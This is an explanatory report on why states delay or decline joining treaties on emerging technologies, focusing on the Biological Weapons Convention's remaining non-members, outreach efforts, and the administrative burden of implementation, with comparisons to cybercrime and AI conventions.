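# Why States Stay Outside Treaties on Emerging Technologies

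## How states join treaties, and who stays outside

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds only the states that accept it. Governments that want a common rule on a new technology have to draft a text, open it to other states and persuade each one to join through its own domestic procedure. Some states join within months, others take decades, and a few never join.

Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide for states that have not joined from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), counts 189 parties. Of the eight states still outside, Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria signed but never ratified, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel never signed.

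A treaty can include nearly every state and still lack those whose absence matters most. Eight states are only about 4 percent of the world's total, but a headcount gives Djibouti the same weight as Israel. Three of the eight (Egypt, Israel and Syria) are neighbours or near-neighbours that have fought several wars with one another. The problem is worse for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), whose roughly 178 ratifying states include only two of the nine with nuclear weapons, Britain and France.

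New technologies add a difficulty, because states must decide on a rule before they know what they will give up by accepting it. "Emerging technology" has no agreed legal definition, but a usable one is a technology whose uses and risks were still unsettled when states drafted the treaty on it. Biology in the early 1970s qualifies. Genetic engineering barely existed, and the drafters of the BWC allowed for new methods by banning agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Genetically modified crops in the 1990s, computer crime around 2000 and artificial intelligence now also qualify. Poison gas and nuclear explosions fit less well, since armies had known both for decades by the time diplomats finished the treaties on them in the 1990s. Those treaties are still worth studying beside the others, because they provide much of the evidence on inspections and on how military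 rivals behave.

### From signature to the first report

A hypothetical mid-sized country, Velia, helps negotiate a treaty on a new technology, and its foreign minister signs the treaty when it opens for signature. Signing formally expresses Velia's support, but for most multilateral treaties it does not yet oblige a state to carry out the treaty's duties.

The text then goes back to Velia for review. Government lawyers compare it with existing law, ministries argue over which of them will run it, and in many countries parliament has to vote. If the treaty is approved, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs an instrument of ratification, the document by which Velia consents to be bound by the treaty. A diplomat then hands it to the depositary, the government or organization that keeps the treaty's official records. The BWC has three depositaries (Russia, the United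 Kingdom and the United States), but a state only has to deposit its instrument with one of them.

States usually sign a treaty soon after its text is adopted, but they often take years to ratify it. Mazzega, in *Environmental ratification moves*, measured these delays across 51 environmental treaties. The median signature came 35 days after adoption, and the median ratification more than five years after. Counted from a state's own signature, the median wait for ratification was 2.7 years and the longest was 40. These figures exclude signatories that never ratified, so they understate the delay. Delays also varied widely between treaties. The median ratification of the Paris Agreement on climate change came less than a year after adoption, compared with about 13 years for a 1997 convention on international rivers.

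Velia may not be bound as soon as it ratifies, because a treaty binds states only once it enters into force, usually after a set number of them have ratified. The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organization's members. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then enters into force at the start of the next month. The CTBT has a far stricter condition, since every state on a named list must ratify it.

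A state that joins a treaty already in force waits less time to be bound by it. The Biological Weapons Convention binds a new member on the day it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. Papua New Guinea joined the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, on 6 May 2026, and the date of entry into force for that country is 1 September 2026.

Papua New Guinea became a party by accession, which means joining in one step without having signed first. Accession is now the only way for a state that never signed the BWC to join, because signature closed when the treaty entered into force in 1975. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel would have to join this way. A state that accedes has the same duties as one that signed and ratified.

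Some treaties restrict who can join. The Budapest Convention requires an invitation for any country that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help draft it, and most invitations expire. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a status list from June of that year, names thirteen invited states. Trinidad and Tobago had until October 2026 to act on its invitation, and South Korea had until February 2028.

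A new state can also join a treaty by succession. If a province of Velia becomes independent, the new state can file an instrument of succession and take over Velia's commitment. It inherits the treaty instead of choosing it afresh, which is one reason a membership list is an imperfect record of deliberate decisions.

Article IV of the BWC requires each party to take any national measures needed to prohibit and prevent the making and keeping of biological weapons. UNODA advises that every party has to adopt such measures, whatever its legal system, because none of the convention's provisions apply automatically inside a country. Velia's officials would then draft implementing legislation, which turns the treaty's duties into domestic law that courts and police can enforce. They would also name a national contact point, which the parties encourage but the treaty does not require.

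States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention would also send in a set of forms by 15 April each year. Parties agreed on this exchange in 1986, eleven years after the treaty entered into force, to reduce suspicion about one another's laboratories. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and any past work on offensive weapons.

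Membership dues are unlikely to keep any state out. UNODA estimates that Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia would each owe $21, Chad $64 and Israel $11,922. The staff time needed to write a law and fill in the forms is a greater burden for a small ministry.

### What a state outside still owes

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. Israel is not a party to the BWC, so it has no duty under the convention to report on its laboratories. It also has no claim to the help that Article VII offers a party endangered by someone else's violation, and no access to the database through which parties offer each other equipment and training.

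A state that stays out of a treaty can still be bound by other law on the same subject. Customary law, the body of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty, binds parties and non-parties alike. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on all states. Its resolution 1540 of 2004 requires them to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Chad therefore has to outlaw a private germ-weapons laboratory even if it never joins the BWC. As a non-party, it is not bound by the treaty's ban on a state's own weapons work or expected to submit yearly reports.

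A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification is not yet bound by its terms, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force has the same duty, provided the wait is not unduly long. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty reaches. A signatory of the test-ban treaty would probably breach it by carrying out a nuclear explosion, but probably not by failing to set up a monitoring station.

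A state can also end the duty easily. In 2002 the United States sent a short letter saying that it would not join the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000, and that it had no legal obligations from its signature. The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but not ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law.

### Current membership

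Strictly, a party is a state that has consented to a treaty that is in force for it. Official pages use the word more loosely. The Council of Europe lists the European Union under "Parties" to its AI convention, which is not yet in force and so binds nobody. Three of the seven treaties below have no parties in the strict sense, regardless of how many signatures they have.

The treaties impose very different obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans an entire class of weapons, and its inspectors check compliance. It had 193 members when they met in The Hague in November 2026, according to TASS, the Russian news agency. The Cartagena Protocol governs trade in living genetically modified organisms. The Budapest Convention requires its members to outlaw a common list of computer crimes and to share electronic evidence. It had 82 parties after Papua New Guinea's accession, according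 to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Seychelles acceded in September and Kazakhstan in October.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime addresses many of the same issues but has different political origins. heise online's *Unlimited Evidence Gathering* reported that it opened for signature in October 2025 and stays open until the end of 2026. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. India and Norway signed in late September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Vietnam has ratified it, while the United States has not signed.

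The AI convention requires members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but exempts national security and defence. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories. The EU ratified in May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

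| Treaty | Opened | Parties | Notable non-parties | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 189 | Egypt and Syria (signed); Israel | 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 193 | Israel (signed); Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan | November 2026 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | None, not in force; 178 ratifications | United States, China, Israel, Iran, Egypt (signed); Russia (signed, withdrew its ratification in 2023); India, Pakistan, North Korea | 2024 |
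| Cartagena Protocol | 2000 | 173 | Canada and Argentina (signed); United States, Australia, Russia | 2024 |
| Budapest Convention | 2001 | 82, before the accessions of Seychelles and Kazakhstan | Russia, China, India | May 2026 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 2025 | None, not in force | United States | September 2026 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2024 | None, not in force; 2 ratifications | United States, United Kingdom, Japan (signed); China, India | November 2026 |

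The figures for the test-ban treaty and the Cartagena Protocol are older than the others, so they may miss a recent ratification.

The table gives little support for the idea that a particular type of state stays out of treaties. North Korea belongs to the BWC but not to the CWC. Egypt signed the BWC but refused to sign the CWC, while Israel signed the CWC but not the BWC. The United States is a party to both weapons conventions and to the Budapest Convention, but not to the other four treaties. Russia and China stay out of the Budapest Convention but have signed the competing UN treaty. A state's decision seems to depend on what it would lose by joining a given treaty, so the obstacles have to be examined treaty by treaty.

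The United States and the United Kingdom signed the AI convention the day it opened for signature, in September 2024, and had not ratified it a little over two years later. That is still within the median wait that Mazzega found for environmental treaties, so calling the delay a refusal would be premature.

### Why membership is a poor measure of agreement

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2009) offers a way to sort these cases, dividing governments into three groups by how they approach human rights treaties. Sincere ratifiers value the treaty's content and expect to comply. "False negatives" may be committed to the treaty in principle but fail to ratify because political or institutional hurdles at home make ratification too difficult. Strategic ratifiers join because other countries are joining and they want to avoid criticism or please some audience,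 and they hope nobody will hold them to the treaty.

Her usual example of a false negative is the United States, which for decades declined to ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights even though the covenant closely resembles the American Bill of Rights. Classifying states by membership alone would group it with governments that reject the covenant because they jail their critics.

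Simmons argues that ratification mostly reflects what governments want and already do, adjusted for the burdens they expect it to bring. The exceptions arise where domestic institutions make ratification more burdensome for a willing government, or where poor information lets an unwilling one believe that it will escape scrutiny. She rejects the view, which she attributes to the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, that ratifying lets governments express support for good principles with almost no burden. If that were true, she answers, every government would ratify at once. But the covenant took ten years to collect the 35 ratifications it needed, and after twenty years only slightly more than half of the world's countries had joined the convention against torture.

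The argument about human rights treaties needs some care when applied to arms treaties. A government that ratifies the torture convention in bad faith mostly harms its own people, but one that joins a weapons ban in bad faith endangers its rivals, who therefore have a much stronger reason to demand verification, the means of checking that others comply. The point about information still largely applies, though. The BWC has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it in 1975, served as one of its three depositaries, and went on to run an enormous secret germ-weapons programme while remaining a party.

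It is also a mistake to assume that states outside a treaty reject everything in it. According to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, more than 164 countries, about twice the number of parties, have used the Budapest Convention as a guideline, checklist or model for their own laws. Many states outside the convention have therefore found parts of it useful, though they may not agree with all of it. A government can, for example, copy the list of crimes and reject the duty to share evidence.

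A state's absence from a treaty needs an explanation before it can count as opposition. Diplomats often blame a "lack of political will", but that phrase covers governments that give the treaty low priority, face opposition at home or have interests that run against it. The obstacles are easier to test separately. Officials may barely know the treaty or may misread what it would require of them. They may understand it but lack the lawyers, laboratories or money to carry it out. A willing government may fail to get the treaty through parliament, or may ratify it and then have to wait for other states whose ratification the treaty requires. A government may fear that a rival will stay out or cheat, or may calculate that it can benefit from other states' restraint without joining. It may also want to protect an export industry or prefer a competing treaty.

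## What non-members of the Biological Weapons Convention say keeps them out

In 2007 and 2008 the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a small advocacy group in Geneva, asked governments outside the BWC why they had not joined. Its study, *Building a Global Ban* (2009), counted 32 such states, 34 years after the treaty entered into force. Thirteen had signed but not ratified it, and the other nineteen had not signed. Most were poor or very small, including Tanzania, Myanmar and Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,000 people.

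The group had unusually good access to officials from non-member states. From February 2006 to April 2008 it ran the European Union's first programme to widen the treaty's membership, with more than €500,000 from the EU. It held seminars for non-members in Nairobi, Bangkok, Costa Rica, Dakar and Rome, and officials from non-member states got used to asking its staff questions about the treaty. For the study, staff sent out questionnaires, interviewed officials and invited the countries to contribute. Authors from Comoros, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti and Israel wrote chapters, and staff wrote the other country chapters from correspondence, interviews and public documents.

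The group wanted these states to join, and so did the British Foreign Office, which paid to publish the study. This may have affected the answers. An official who tells a campaigner that the ministry needs more information avoids giving offence, commits the government to nothing and may be offered a funded trip. Only 15 of the 32 states have a chapter, Egypt is not among them, and nobody counted how many governments gave each reason. The study is therefore much better at describing how accession stalls than at ranking the causes.

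Kathryn McLaughlin, the group's acting director, sorted the answers into five reasons:

- lack of information about the treaty
- misunderstanding of what it requires
- the burden on a government's resources
- low priority, or little interest
- constitutional or organizational difficulties, such as a suspended parliament or the lack of a responsible ministry

She added that many states had several of these problems at once.

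### How ignorance holds up a decision

Some officials told the group's staff that they had never heard of the convention. Many of their countries had gained independence after the treaty entered into force, so no earlier government had negotiated or signed it. The treaty also had no permanent office to tell them about it until late 2006, when its members created the Implementation Support Unit, a team of three in Geneva that organizes meetings and answers queries. Before then, officials who wanted to know more had no obvious person to ask, and some states reported that they had given up and lost interest.

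Officials in Comoros, an island state between Mozambique and Madagascar, had trouble getting the text of the convention. A Comoros representative attended the Nairobi seminar in June 2006 and asked the organizers for documents. According to Idaroussi Aboudou Mohamed, who wrote the Comoros chapter, the documents never arrived, and nobody could find a copy of the convention in the capital. The official responsible for weapons treaties had to duplicate the one copy that had come back from Nairobi. He then had the convention put before the Council of Ministers and submitted to parliament for its November 2006 session.

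Djibouti's procedure for joining the convention called for 90 paper copies of the text, 25 for ministers and 65 for members of parliament. The ministry in charge had no equipment to print them and no budget to pay someone else to do it. The depositary governments generally did not send paper copies, and some non-members took this as a sign that the convention's members did not think it important.

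Even a task as small as photocopying the convention can stall accession when no senior official is pushing for it. The convention has only 15 articles, and a government determined to join would have copied them. Lack of information and low priority are therefore hard to separate in practice.

Comoros offers the best evidence that information and attention matter, because it was considering the Chemical Weapons Convention at almost the same time as the BWC. Its officials attended a workshop on the chemical treaty in October 2005. In February 2006, the organization that runs that treaty sent four people, including a lawyer, to Comoros for three days, where they met politicians, customs officers and the security services. Comoros ratified the chemical treaty that August. It did not join the BWC until February 2025, more than 18 years after the Nairobi seminar. The comparison is imperfect because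 a crisis over the separatist island of Anjouan was taking up parliament's time when the BWC reached it. Mohamed nevertheless reported that neither parliament nor the president's office objected in principle.

Once officials have the text, they have to decide which department is responsible for it. Biological weapons concern soldiers, doctors, vets, customs officers and the police, so each ministry can reasonably regard the treaty as another's responsibility. A Tanzanian representative said that his government could not decide whether the convention belonged to the military, the foreign ministry or some other department, and that it could not proceed until this was decided. Tanzania signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 2019. Mauritania had no disarmament office, and its representative suggested that the support unit contact the officials who handled the chemical weapons treaty.

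Knowledge of the convention can also remain limited to a few officials. Haiti had sent representatives to five official BWC meetings by the end of 2008, and they repeatedly asked for an event in Haiti that would bring the relevant ministries together. The group relayed the request, but no member state acted on it. Haiti's foreign ministry, meanwhile, was "not convinced of the need to ratify". McLaughlin found that by 2009 foreign ministries generally knew more about the convention than they had a few years earlier, but most members of parliament and officials in other ministries did not.

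### Misreading the treaty, or disagreeing about its value

Some governments thought that the Chemical Weapons Convention already covered biological weapons. The confusion is understandable because both treaties ban an entire class of weapons and both cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce, but the chemical treaty does not cover bacteria or viruses. The mistake could have affected many states, since 26 of the 32 non-members had joined the chemical treaty.

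Others believed that a country with no biological weapons had no reason to join. Guyana turned down an invitation to the 2007 seminar in Costa Rica for this reason. Andorra replied to the group's questionnaire that the convention had little relevance because Andorra had never allowed any nuclear, chemical or biological weapons activity on its territory. It added that staying out did not necessarily harm the treaty's aims.

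Andorra's answer misreads the convention, since a member's duties extend to what private groups do on its territory. It is easier to defend as a judgement about priorities. Andorra's penal code already made it a crime to use genetic technology to produce biological weapons, and also punished trafficking and stockpiling, so joining the BWC would have changed little inside the country.

In Cameroon, the obstacle was closer to real confusion. By late 2008 the government had a draft law and the support of several ministries, and the file had gone to the president. Progress then stalled over what "biological arms" meant and why the issue mattered to a country that had none.

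In a chapter on sub-Saharan Africa, Chandre Gould and Amelia du Rand dispute that non-members would join the convention if they understood it. They argue that African governments had sound reasons to give it little attention. None of these governments saw biological weapons as a serious threat, but they constantly faced natural epidemics. The convention had no way to enforce its ban or check what members declared, and negotiations to add such measures had collapsed in 2001, with the United States among the opponents. Richer members had also provided little of the cooperation on disease that the convention promises.

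A government could know all this and still give the treaty low priority. Chad's government seemed close to that position. One of its officials told the group that Chad was unsure whether joining was in its interest and would have to weigh the costs and benefits first. Some of what McLaughlin classed as misunderstanding was probably disagreement about whether the treaty was worth the work, which a seminar on its contents would not resolve.

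### States that did not know whether they belonged

It was unclear whether a few former colonies were already members. Britain ratified the BWC in 1975 for its overseas territories as well as for itself. Tuvalu, a group of nine Pacific islands, became independent from Britain in 1978. That year its prime minister wrote to the United Nations, asking other states to presume that treaties from the colonial period still applied unless Tuvalu decided otherwise. On that wording, Tuvalu had arguably been a member of the BWC all along. Yet it did not include the convention when it listed its weapons treaties for a Security Council committee in 2007. Neighbouring Kiribati sent a similar letter after its independence in 1979 and later told the same committee that it would consider joining.

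Official lists had counted Vanuatu and Dominica as members since 1996, but Vanuatu left the BWC off its own list of treaties, and Dominican officials said it did not appear on theirs. The British treaty office, which should have held their membership documents, had no record of receiving either one. The official total of 163 members in 2009 therefore included two states that apparently did not think they had joined. The mistake lasted more than a decade, perhaps because the BWC has no inspectors who might have discovered that nobody in either country was responsible for the treaty.

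UNODA's *Achieving Universality*, a guidance page for prospective members, explains that a newly independent state usually has to deposit an instrument of succession to succeed to the convention, even if it has already made a general declaration about colonial-era treaties. Dominica and Vanuatu did this in August and September 2016. Tuvalu and Kiribati eventually joined by accession.

These four cases are the clearest examples of a purely administrative obstacle. None of the governments had objected to the ban. Someone had to check the records, notice that a document was missing and persuade a busy foreign ministry to send it.

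### Cost, priorities and politics at home

McLaughlin described the burden of membership, which was mostly administrative work, as one of the obstacles that governments mentioned most often. About 80 percent of non-members belonged to the UN's categories of least developed countries, landlocked least developed countries or small island developing states. This burden cannot be a complete explanation, though, because 26 of these states had accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which involves considerably more administration than the BWC.

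Only a few governments dismissed the BWC outright. Some answered that small arms, landmines or ordinary infectious diseases were far more dangerous to their people. More often, governments said that health, the environment or public finances came first. At the Bangkok seminar, a representative of the Cook Islands said the region worried more about climate change and rising seas than about terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Andorra, which had begun reviewing international treaties only after adopting its first constitution in 1993, decided to deal with human rights treaties first. It had joined about 80 conventions since then and was still studying about 50 more.

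Domestic upheaval could stall a ratification that nobody opposed. Côte d'Ivoire signed the BWC in 1972 but did not begin the process of ratifying it until 2000. An armed crisis broke out in September 2002. According to Konan Kouadio's chapter on the country, parliament spent its sessions from 2003 to 2005 on laws to carry out a peace agreement. In 2006 the opposition argued that deputies could no longer legislate because their mandate had expired, and the dispute paralysed parliament for the year. When parliament resumed work in May 2007, it faced a backlog of treaties and postponed the BWC to the October session. Côte d'Ivoire ratified in March 2016, nearly 44 years after signing.

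These accounts are specific enough to be believable, but they come from governments explaining their own delays. A better test is which of the 32 states joined later.

### Who had joined by 2026

Twenty-four of the 32 states on the 2009 list had joined by May 2025. The State of Palestine and South Sudan, which were not on the list, also joined. UNODA counted 189 members as of April 2026, which leaves eight states outside.

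Daniel Feakes had predicted roughly this pattern in the study's opening chapter. He expected many of the states with other priorities to join if they had time, information and help. He thought Egypt, Israel and Syria would be much harder to persuade, and that the Middle East would probably be the most serious obstacle to universal membership.

| States outside in 2009 | Number | Joined by 2026 | Still outside |
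|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Israel and Syria | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All others | 29 | 24 | 5 |

The contrast supports the view that ignorance and weak administration are easier to overcome than a security conflict. But the sample is small, and the three Middle Eastern states are not independent cases. Syria had indicated that it would not ratify until Egypt and Israel were also bound, so its absence depended partly on theirs. The comparison is in effect between one regional conflict and 29 other states.

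The list can also be divided by CWC membership, which reflects what governments had done rather than what they told campaigners. Of the 26 states on the list that belonged to the chemical treaty in 2009, 22 have since joined the BWC, compared with only two of the six outside it, Angola and Myanmar. States that had accepted one ban on weapons of mass destruction were evidently much more likely to accept another. This fits the study's claim that most non-members had no deep objection to the BWC. But the six outside both treaties included Egypt, Israel and Syria, so the two comparisons overlap heavily.

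The study's predictions of when particular states would join were much less accurate. It gave an outlook for most of the countries it examined, sometimes based on statements by their officials or by the diplomats who chaired the treaty's meetings.

| State | Outlook in 2008 or 2009 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | Officials called accession imminent | Joined January 2013 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Treaty's chair hoped for ratification within a year | Joined March 2016 |
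| Angola | A good candidate to join fairly soon | Joined July 2016 |
| Guyana | Early ratification looked doubtful | Joined March 2013 |
| Andorra | Accession looked unlikely in the near future | Joined March 2015 |
| Central African Republic | Unlikely soon without a sustained campaign and practical help | Joined September 2018 |
| Haiti | Unlikely without regular contact and specific help | Still outside |
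| Chad | Unlikely in the near future | Still outside |
| Israel | Dependent on major political change in the region | Still outside |
| Syria | No sign of ratification | Still outside |

Cameroon's accession was supposedly imminent, but Guyana, which had declined even to attend a seminar, joined only two months after Cameroon did. Andorra joined before Angola. An official's statement that a government intends to join is weak evidence of when it will, because the official may not control the agenda of the cabinet or parliament. A dismissive answer also doesn't seem to rule out joining later, at least where the government has no military reason for staying out.

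### How much outreach changed

The 24 accessions do not prove that better information led these states to join. Nobody tested the seminars by offering them to some countries and not others, and most non-members received several kinds of outreach over many years. Governments also changed, wars ended and parliaments worked through their backlogs, so a state that joined in 2016 might have done so without any further contact.

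Outreach has had little obvious effect on the overall pace of accessions. With almost no organized recruitment, membership rose from 64 at the end of 1975 to 155 at the end of 2006, or about three states a year. It rose by another 34 by May 2025, or slightly less than two a year. Some slowing was inevitable, because the number of states left to recruit had fallen from about 40 to eight. Even so, no state joined between December 2008 and March 2011, although the European Union had adopted a second programme in November 2008.

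Individual cases are more encouraging. In June 2008 the group helped organize a seminar in Malawi for politicians and officials, and Malawi's ambassador to the United Nations later said the seminar had helped persuade them that the country should ratify. Malawi ratified in April 2013, so if the seminar made the difference, it took almost five years to do so.

The Pacific accessions of 2024 came much more quickly. In January 2024 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, met the ambassadors of Kiribati, Micronesia and Tuvalu in New York. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Report on universalization activities* (2024), UN staff held a workshop in Brisbane later that month, with support from Australia and the European Union. They explained the benefits and duties of membership and the legal steps for joining to delegations from Kiribati and Tuvalu. Representatives of Fiji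 and Samoa, which had already joined, attended to describe their experience. Tuvalu acceded five months later, on 28 June.

Micronesia was invited to Brisbane but did not attend. UN staff instead briefed its officials online on 29 February, covering the same legal steps and the help available for carrying out the treaty. Micronesia acceded on 12 July. In August, the European Union paid for a delegation from Kiribati to observe a meeting of the treaty's members in Geneva. Kiribati acceded on 20 May 2025, according to an American government statement carried by the New Zealand news site Scoop in *Kiribati Accedes To The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). With its accession, every state in the Asia-Pacific region belonged to the treaty.

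Comoros joined by finishing work that had begun in 2006. UN staff stayed in contact after a high-level parliamentary visit in March 2023 and a regional workshop that June. On 19 July 2024 the National Assembly approved a decree authorizing the president to accede. Comoros took almost seven more months to deposit its accession document, and became the 188th member on 14 February 2025. A background paper from the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) records that officials in Comoros held a national workshop in July 2025 on how to carry out their new duties.

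The BWC Implementation Support Unit attributes the accessions of Tuvalu and Micronesia to outreach, but it was reporting on its own work, and the United States had also been lobbying both governments. The timing still makes the claim plausible, because both states had stayed outside for decades without any known objection and then joined within months of learning which document to send and where. Kiribati received the same briefing at the Brisbane workshop but took 16 months to join.

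In November 2024, when ten states were still outside, the unit sorted them by their progress towards joining.

| Progress in November 2024 | States | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Well advanced | Comoros, Kiribati | Both joined in 2025 |
| Started | Chad | Outside |
| Waiting for information or help, or busy with other priorities | Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia | All outside |
| No action expected soon | Egypt, Israel, Syria | All outside |

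These categories proved more reliable than the 2008 and 2009 forecasts, although officials had an easier task. For instance, Comoros's parliament had already approved accession.

Chad shows why the Pacific results may not apply to other countries. It sent a delegation to a regional workshop, and senior foreign ministry officials visited Geneva in December 2023. In February 2024, UN staff spent two days in the capital, N'Djamena, with the people responsible for the decision. Chad received at least as much attention as Tuvalu, yet it had not joined more than two years later. The 2009 study had described Chad as poor, unstable and burdened with refugees from two neighbouring countries.

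States with weak governments can still join. The Central African Republic, which had a similar history of coups and rebellion, ratified in 2018, and South Sudan acceded in 2023. But weak government can reduce both the outreach a state receives and its ability to respond. In 2024 the support unit had no new information to report on Haiti or Somalia, and its entry on Eritrea listed only one meeting, with a diplomat in Geneva. Comparing these states with Tuvalu cannot separate the effect of less outreach from the effect of instability, because the two tend to occur together. UN staff may also have concentrated on the governments that seemed most likely to join, which would make outreach look more effective than it was.

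Djibouti's absence is hard to attribute to ignorance of the treaty. According to the 2009 study's chapter on Djibouti, the country accepted the need to join and had passed the file to the officials who dealt with chemical weapons. It attended the BWC's 2022 review conference as a non-member, and in 2024 the support unit said it was in close contact with the government about accession. By April 2026, Djibouti's officials had known about the treaty for almost 20 years, but the country still had not joined.

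## Lacking the staff, laws and money to implement

Dues are too low to explain why a state like Djibouti stays outside the BWC. UNODA estimates that Djibouti would owe $21, Haiti $128, Syria $2,361 and Egypt $2,954, and its estimates for all eight non-members total about $17,500. The sums are low because the money only has to cover official meetings and a small support unit, and because members divide the bill by the scale the UN uses for its own budget, under which poor countries pay very little.

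Any serious burden must therefore come from the work that membership creates. A government may lack the staff to complete the steps for joining. It may also be able to join but unable to do what the treaty then requires, and officials who foresee this may delay joining.

### From legal review to the yearly meeting

The table lists the tasks in their usual order. UNODA gives no estimate of staff time, so the staff days are assumptions for Velia, treated here as a poor country with no high-containment laboratories.

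| Step | Usual timing | What the BWC involves | Assumed staff days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Before joining | Comparing 15 articles with existing law | 10 |
| Translation | Before joining | A text that ministers and members of parliament can read | 5 |
| Consultation between ministries | Before joining | Agreement among defence, health, agriculture, customs and police | 25 |
| Drafting and passing legislation | After joining, in some countries before | A ban that courts can enforce | 90 |
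| Naming a responsible office | After joining, though ministries often argue about it before | A national contact point | 5 |
| Licensing and border control | After joining | Checks on transfers of dangerous agents and equipment | 40 |
| First annual report | After joining | Forms on laboratories, outbreaks, laws and vaccine factories | 30 |
| Receiving inspectors | After joining | Nothing, since the BWC has no inspectors | 0 |
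| Attending meetings | After joining | Trips to Geneva, some of which a sponsorship programme can pay for | 10 |

On these assumptions, Velia's officials would spend 40 days on the work before joining and 175 days afterwards. If an official costs the government $25 a day, the 215 days would cost $5,375, more than 250 times Djibouti's dues. Half as many days would still cost more than 100 times the dues.

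Even so, $5,375 is a small sum for a government, and qualified people are harder to find. If all the work fell to a treaty office with two lawyers, each working 220 days a year, it would take almost half their time, and they would have other treaties to work on too.

States outside the BWC already have to do some of this work. Security Council resolution 1540 obliges every state to outlaw work on biological weapons by non-state actors, and according to UNODA, implementing the BWC also helps a state comply with the resolution. A ministry that attributes the whole implementing law to BWC membership therefore overestimates the work that joining adds, though it may also have neglected the resolution.

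Other treaties require more of their members. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has to set up a national authority, submit its first declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and admit inspectors to the sites it declares. The UN's 2000 protocol against migrant smuggling requires members to create several criminal offences, check travel documents when another member asks, help stop ships that are smuggling migrants, and take back smuggled migrants who are their citizens.

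Duties that begin only after a state joins a treaty can still delay its joining. Some governments, including Canada's, normally pass the implementing law before they ratify. If Velia did the same, the work it had to finish before joining would rise from 40 days to 130. Even where the law can wait, a finance ministry may ask what the treaty will cost before the cabinet discusses it, and nobody can answer until the government decides which office will do the work. A ministry that expects to have to write the yearly report has a reason to argue that another department should handle the treaty. Because BWC membership takes effect at once, a careful legal adviser may also warn that Velia would be in breach from its first day if it had no law ready.

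### Whether weaker governments join later

For decades, officials have blamed staff shortages for delays in accepting treaties. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) describes a 1971 study by Schachter and colleagues of how states had accepted 81 UN treaties. They interviewed national representatives, legal advisers and UN experts, and concluded that states often delayed without having decided against a treaty. Some countries had nobody to translate the text into local languages, and others had too few staff or too small a budget to deal with treaties at all. Small countries and newer UN members rarely ratified. A League of Nations committee had earlier reported similar causes, including complicated administration, the need for new laws and the extra spending they would bring, but it also listed lack of interest.

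Non-members of the BWC gave much the same answers in the 2009 study, and the burden on resources was among the obstacles they mentioned most often. All of this evidence comes from officials explaining their own governments' delays, which weakens it.

Schloenhardt and Macdonald (2015), in *Barriers to Ratification of the United Nations Protocol*, studied 45 states outside the migrant-smuggling protocol, which had 141 parties by July 2015. They relied on negotiating records, the reservations of states that had joined, and the non-members' wealth, location and migration patterns, because non-members rarely explain themselves in public. They concluded that the main barriers were limited capacity, a belief that the protocol was irrelevant and a lack of political will. They also thought that many states misunderstood what it required.

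The evidence that limited capacity keeps states out of treaties is mostly indirect. Of the non-members in the UN's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, 22 ranked low or medium and 14 ranked high or very high. Schloenhardt and Macdonald don't give the same breakdown for the protocol's members, so these figures can't show that non-members were poorer than members.

The regional figures count against lack of capacity as the main explanation. About 73 percent of African states had joined the protocol, compared with 40 percent in Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes wealthy states such as Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Yet 80 percent of Asia-Pacific states had joined the parent treaty, the UN convention against organized crime. Many of these governments had evidently managed to get the convention through their ministries but did not join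 the protocol. A general shortage of lawyers does not explain that well, although the protocol's own demands, such as border equipment and the return of migrants, might.

Qatar and Singapore plausibly stayed outside the protocol because it was irrelevant to them, as neither produced nor hosted many refugees. (Schloenhardt and Macdonald used refugee numbers as a proxy because data on smuggling barely exist.) Irrelevance is not a plausible reason for Pakistan and Afghanistan, which also stayed out. Pakistan hosted about 1.5 million refugees in 2014, and about 2.6 million people had fled Afghanistan. Afghanistan may have had good reason to stay out because the protocol would have required it to take back smuggled citizens, but that would be a conflicting interest rather than a lack of capacity.

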